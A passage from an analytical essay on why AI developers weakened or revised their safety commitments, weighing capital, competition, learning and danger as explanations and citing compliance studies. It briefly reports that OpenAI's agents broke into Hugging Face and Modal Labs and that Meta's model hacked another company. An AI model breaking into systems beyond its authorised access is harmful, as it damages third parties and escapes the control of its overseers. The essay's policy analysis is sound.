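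A developer in a democratic country could also refuse. Under Anthropic's June wording, one refusal by a developer near the frontier might release everyone else from the promise, and the last company to agree could demand favorable terms. Treaties sometimes avoid this problem by taking effect once enough parties have joined. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, took effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialized countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's promise currently has such a threshold, but either company could promise to slow down once companies with a stated share of the world's AI computing power had agreed.

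### Whether the calls serve the companies

Many skeptics think these proposals are good for business. Scientific American reported that some saw Anthropic's June warning as a strategy to attract regulation to the frontier while the company kept racing there. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* similarly argued that Amodei's calls for aggressive regulation deserve some skepticism because he has so much invested in the AI race.

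The companies would gain from a slowdown that applied to everyone, because they could spend less on the next model without losing customers to each other. Amodei presented a coordinated slowdown as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Audits and evaluators would also take a larger share of a small company's income than of a large one's.

But the proposals would hurt different companies. A limit on capability restrains whichever lab reaches it first and gives the others time to catch up, so it is an odd choice for a leader trying to protect its position. OpenAI's published perplexity scores gave competitors useful information, and Anthropic gave outsiders unusual access. The charge that a company is protecting its position is more convincing when it asks for costly rules on everyone while avoiding any limit on its own speed. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting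 small developers from requirements meant for frontier models and having people outside the leading labs set the limits.

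## Competing explanations for the changes, tested against other developers

Self-interest may explain some of the calls for a slowdown, but it is too general to explain why a company changed a particular promise when it did. The people involved have offered four narrower explanations: the need for capital, competition between labs, learning from experience, and changing beliefs about how near and how dangerous advanced AI is.

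### What each explanation predicts

OpenAI has long said that it needed far more money than donors would give. In May 2025, Altman said that raising money would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company" (Fortune, 2025). If the need for capital drives the changes, companies should revise their promises around the time they raise money or list their shares, and should mostly revise the promises that cost investors something.

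Employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said "intense competitive pressure" prevents any lab from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that when one lab weakens its safety standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. If competition explains the changes, we would expect companies to weaken their promises to act alone, make more conditional promises, and retreat from commitments after a competitor does.

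Altman usually explains changes in OpenAI's principles as learning, and his main example is the exaggerated fears about GPT-2. Google gives a similar reason for rewriting its AI principles in 2025, saying they now reflect its "latest understanding" of opportunities and risks (Google (2026)). If companies are learning, their revisions should cite specific evidence they lacked when they made the promises. Some of that evidence should show that they promised too little, so revisions should tighten some promises as well as loosen others.

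Other people in the industry say they have become more worried. Altman called the Hugging Face incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Leo Gao, of OpenAI's technical staff, compared a coming explosion in AI ability to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". If beliefs about danger drive the changes, restraint should return after alarming incidents. Beliefs about timing are harder to test, because a developer who thinks AGI is close might slow down or decide it has to get there first.

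### How the predictions fit the dated changes

| Change | Capital | Competition | Learning | Danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI removes its profit caps, October 2025 | Fits | Partly fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Anthropic drops its general pledge to pause, February 2026 | Unclear | Fits | Partly fits | Opposite |
| Altman publishes five principles, April 2026 | Partly fits | Unclear | Partly fits | Doesn't fit |
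| Anthropic offers to slow down if others do, June 2026 | Doesn't fit | Fits | Partly fits | Fits |
| OpenAI pauses training on its own, August and September 2026 | Opposite | Opposite | Fits | Fits |
| Anthropic's trust loses a guaranteed board seat before the listing, October 2026 | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

The need for capital best explains changes in who owns and controls the companies. Investors reportedly demanded the end of OpenAI's profit caps, and Anthropic rearranged its board when it was about to sell shares. But the need for capital does not easily explain why OpenAI left its promise to stop competing with a careful rival unchanged throughout the restructuring, since keeping that promise could lose investors most of the business. Perhaps investors never expected OpenAI to act on it.

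Timing alone is weak evidence because these companies raise money so often. If a company raises money every six months, and a revision counts as "near" a funding round when it comes within two months before or after, then four of every six months are near a round. Two-thirds of revisions made on random dates would therefore seem to confirm the explanation.

Competition fits Anthropic's conduct in the first half of 2026 very well. Anthropic dropped a promise to act alone, kept promises to delay that depend on what rivals do, and then offered to slow down with others. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge in 2023, so competition can explain the change only if the pressure increased. The pressure probably did increase, but nobody has a good measure of it. OpenAI moved in the opposite direction that September, when Pachocki promised to withhold further scaling as needed, whatever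 rivals did.

Anthropic had learned specific and mostly new things by February 2026, since it cited inconclusive safety tests and a report on how hard it is to stop state hackers. These findings were a reason to redesign the tests, but it is less obvious that they were a reason to stop promising to pause.

OpenAI's use of GPT-2 is a weaker example of learning. It was clear soon after the model's release in 2019 that it was harmless, but OpenAI did not present it as a lesson about excessive caution until 2025. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* also points out that the principles serve as a justification for OpenAI's business decisions. A lesson and a justification can read the same, but we can tell them apart by checking whether a company also accepts lessons that cost it money, as OpenAI did when it paused training.

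Beliefs about danger explain the changes in the second half of 2026 better than anything else does. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs, and Altman said the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause training. Anthropic made its June offer before that incident, but after disclosing in April that Claude Mythos could find security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. This explanation predicts that developers will tighten their commitments when they see more danger, but in February Anthropic loosened its pledge two weeks after reporting that a dangerous capability had become harder to rule out.

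Some of these explanations are hard to separate. OpenAI needs so much capital largely because its rivals spend heavily, so a change that helps it raise money also helps it compete. A company that pauses after an incident may be acting from fear, from what it learned, or both. Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with Google and Meta makes it possible to separate some of these causes, because Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their existing businesses.

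### Google DeepMind, which had a rich parent

DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010, sold itself to Google in January 2014. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, funding had become uncomfortably tight and Hassabis disliked spending time raising it, but he was not enthusiastic about joining Google. The sale gave DeepMind what Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) called "a parent company that prints cash".

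DeepMind asked for a safeguard in return. In the year before the sale, the two companies reportedly signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would give an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". 9to5Google reported this from The Economist's magazine 1843, which cited a person familiar with the deal. If this is accurate, the board had a stronger claim to control AGI than Anthropic's trustees have ever had.

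Outsiders could not check whether the board did anything. The Guardian repeatedly asked who was on it and received one on-the-record answer, in January 2016. Hassabis said that DeepMind had convened the board, that it was "progressing very well", and that its discussions were confidential.

DeepMind's managers then sought more independence. They proposed a partial spinout and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, but Google's parent, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Alphabet had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses, so letting it go made little financial sense. Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work. It is unclear whether anything from the 2014 agreement survived.

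This history suggests a better version of the capital explanation, in which a developer's promises about control may depend more on who has already funded it than on when it next needs money. After 2014, DeepMind did not have to please new investors, but it still could not regain its independence because Google, which funded it, had no reason to agree. At OpenAI, too, investors who had already put in billions could bargain over the caps on their returns.

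Google's revision of its AI principles in February 2025 is a cleaner test because Google did not need outside funding. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reported, from screenshots of the old page, that Google had removed a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which covered weapons and other technologies likely to cause overall harm. Google also removed a promise not to build surveillance tools that violate international norms. The new principles replace these prohibitions with a call for Google to judge for itself whether each project's benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks, and to stay consistent with international law and human rights.

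Google announced the change in *Responsible AI*, a post in which two executives cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead. They also wrote that experience and research had deepened the company's understanding of AI, but they offered no finding about weapons or surveillance and did not mention the promises they were removing. Competition is therefore the better explanation, although the post was more about rivalry between countries than between labs.

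None of the four explanations fully accounts for what happened at Google. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), an AFP report, says that Google adopted the pledge in 2018 after its employees protested against work for the Pentagon, and removed it weeks after President Trump took office. Staff pressure seems to have produced the promise, and a change of government may have made it easier to drop. The pledge is only partly comparable to OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises because it concerned uses of AI, not the pace of development or who benefits.

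### xAI, which gave up a legal status

Elon Musk set up xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023, according to Peterson's *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*. The Decoder reported that the company's stated purpose was to have a substantial positive impact on society and the environment overall, and that Nevada law required an annual public report on that impact.

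xAI ended its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024, after about a year, according to records filed with Nevada's secretary of state. Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI at the time. CNBC first reported the change, and MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* summarized CNBC's findings. The state records can't establish why xAI ended the status.

Neither the need for capital nor competition seems to explain well why xAI ended its status as a public benefit corporation. xAI had disclosed plans to raise at least $1 billion, but Anthropic has raised far more as a public benefit corporation and kept that form when it sold shares to the public, so the status does not seem to deter many investors. The duties that come with it are also so light that dropping them would hardly help a company catch up with competitors. The simplest possibility is that the status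 meant little to xAI, so even a minor inconvenience was reason enough to end it.

Musk's belief that AI is dangerous did not prevent the change. At the 2026 trial, he testified that operating an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether xAI suffered from that risk, he answered "Yes", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. By then he had folded xAI into SpaceX. Evidently someone can sincerely worry about AI and still give up a safeguard, perhaps because he trusts himself more than his rivals.

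### Meta before and after an incident

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had long favored open-source AI, which anyone can examine and modify. In July 2025, he wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta should share the benefits "as broadly as possible", but would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Fortune (2025) took this as a sign that Meta's AI might soon be too powerful to release openly.

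Beliefs about danger and commercial interest explain this caveat about equally well. Zuckerberg mentioned new safety concerns and early signs of AI systems improving themselves, but a company that spends heavily on a leading model also has a commercial reason not to give it to competitors. A need for capital explains the caveat poorly, since Meta said in the same letter that it had the resources to build massive infrastructure.

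A much better test came in August 2026, days after Meta's model had hacked another company. If incidents bring back restraint, Meta should have become more cautious. Instead, Zuckerberg published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay on whether a few institutions will control superintelligence or everyone will have it. He defended open source and warned against concentrated control, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, asked why Meta thought anyone could control something "exponentially smarter" after such incidents.

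The essay fits Meta's competitive position. Chan and Ortutay note that Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a company that is behind has less to lose by giving models away. Zuckerberg also wanted the authorities to protect distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, which mostly helps developers that are catching up.

But Meta's releases that day were more cautious than the essay. The open-source model, Muse Glimmer, was small enough to run on a personal computer, while Meta planned to offer developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg had kept the promise of broad sharing and, it seems, the 2025 caveat.

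Competition explains the most changes in what the five companies promise, and capital explains the most changes in who controls them. Danger is the least consistent explanation. Similar incidents within a few weeks of each other led OpenAI to pause training but led Zuckerberg to argue for wider distribution, so an incident's effect depends on what a company's leaders already believed. Amodei and Altman had worried for years about losing control of AI, whereas Zuckerberg worried more about who would control it.

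### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

Why promises change matters less if companies ignore them anyway. The best systematic evidence on whether companies keep their promises covers eight commitments on safety, security and public trust that AI companies made to the Biden White House. Fifteen companies signed in 2023, and Apple signed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards for reporting flaws. Two of the researchers independently scored each company using its own public documents up to the end of 2024, and the whole team then settled disagreements.

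OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, Apple came last at 13%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this, including Meta. (The study gives the average here as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% is consistent with the individual scores it describes.)

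Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. None met the criterion on helping citizens understand AI, and only Google and the startup Inflection could show that they gave their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. Companies seem to keep promises most reliably when they would want to do what they promised anyway. Competition and the need for capital would both produce this pattern.

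The scores measure only what companies disclosed. A laboratory that kept its excellent security secret would get a zero for it, and a company could earn a point for one helpful step even if its other actions worked against the same promise. Most companies got full marks on labeling AI-generated sound and images, many of them only because they made no such models. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, which comes down to a single question, means very little. The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anyone's behavior. The scores don't cover broad benefit or racing, because neither was part of the White House commitments.

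By early 2026 the evidence had not improved much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outsiders had rarely assessed whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, partly because no standard audits exist. It also said that companies had kept earlier promises unevenly, citing one study.

### Which way the wording moves

A successor study, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026), traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of developers' safety frameworks and classified every change that affected what a developer had to do. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere.

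| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 |

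These figures suggest that learning doesn't fully explain the changes, because companies that revised their promises purely on the evidence would probably have tightened more of them. But a developer might easily promise too much in its first safety framework. The weakened share also falls to about 48% if new commitments are counted as changes, though some of those commitments may be vague.

The competition explanation also fits the table poorly. If one company's retreat led the others to follow, Google DeepMind and Meta should have weakened their frameworks in 2026, but both strengthened more existing commitments than they weakened. New laws, greater worry about danger, or a wish to look better than Anthropic could each explain this.

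Companies were also more open about strengthening commitments than about weakening them. By Zhu's stricter standard, readers could not have identified 64% of the changes from the developer's own announcement or list of changes; by a looser standard, the figure was 30%. The strict figure was 70% for weakened commitments and 52% for strengthened ones. OpenAI's list of 12 changes, for example, did not mention that it had dropped a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access". xAI did not publish an explanation for any of its revisions. California began requiring developers to justify such changes in January 2026, but the share that readers could not identify did not fall. A company can comply with the law by giving a general reason without listing each commitment it changed.

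No other person checked Zhu's coding. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the initial classification and all of the independent checks, and they often disagreed about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. They agreed much more on the direction of the changes, so that finding is more reliable. But the method gives every change the same weight, so Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause counts the same as a small change to a testing schedule.
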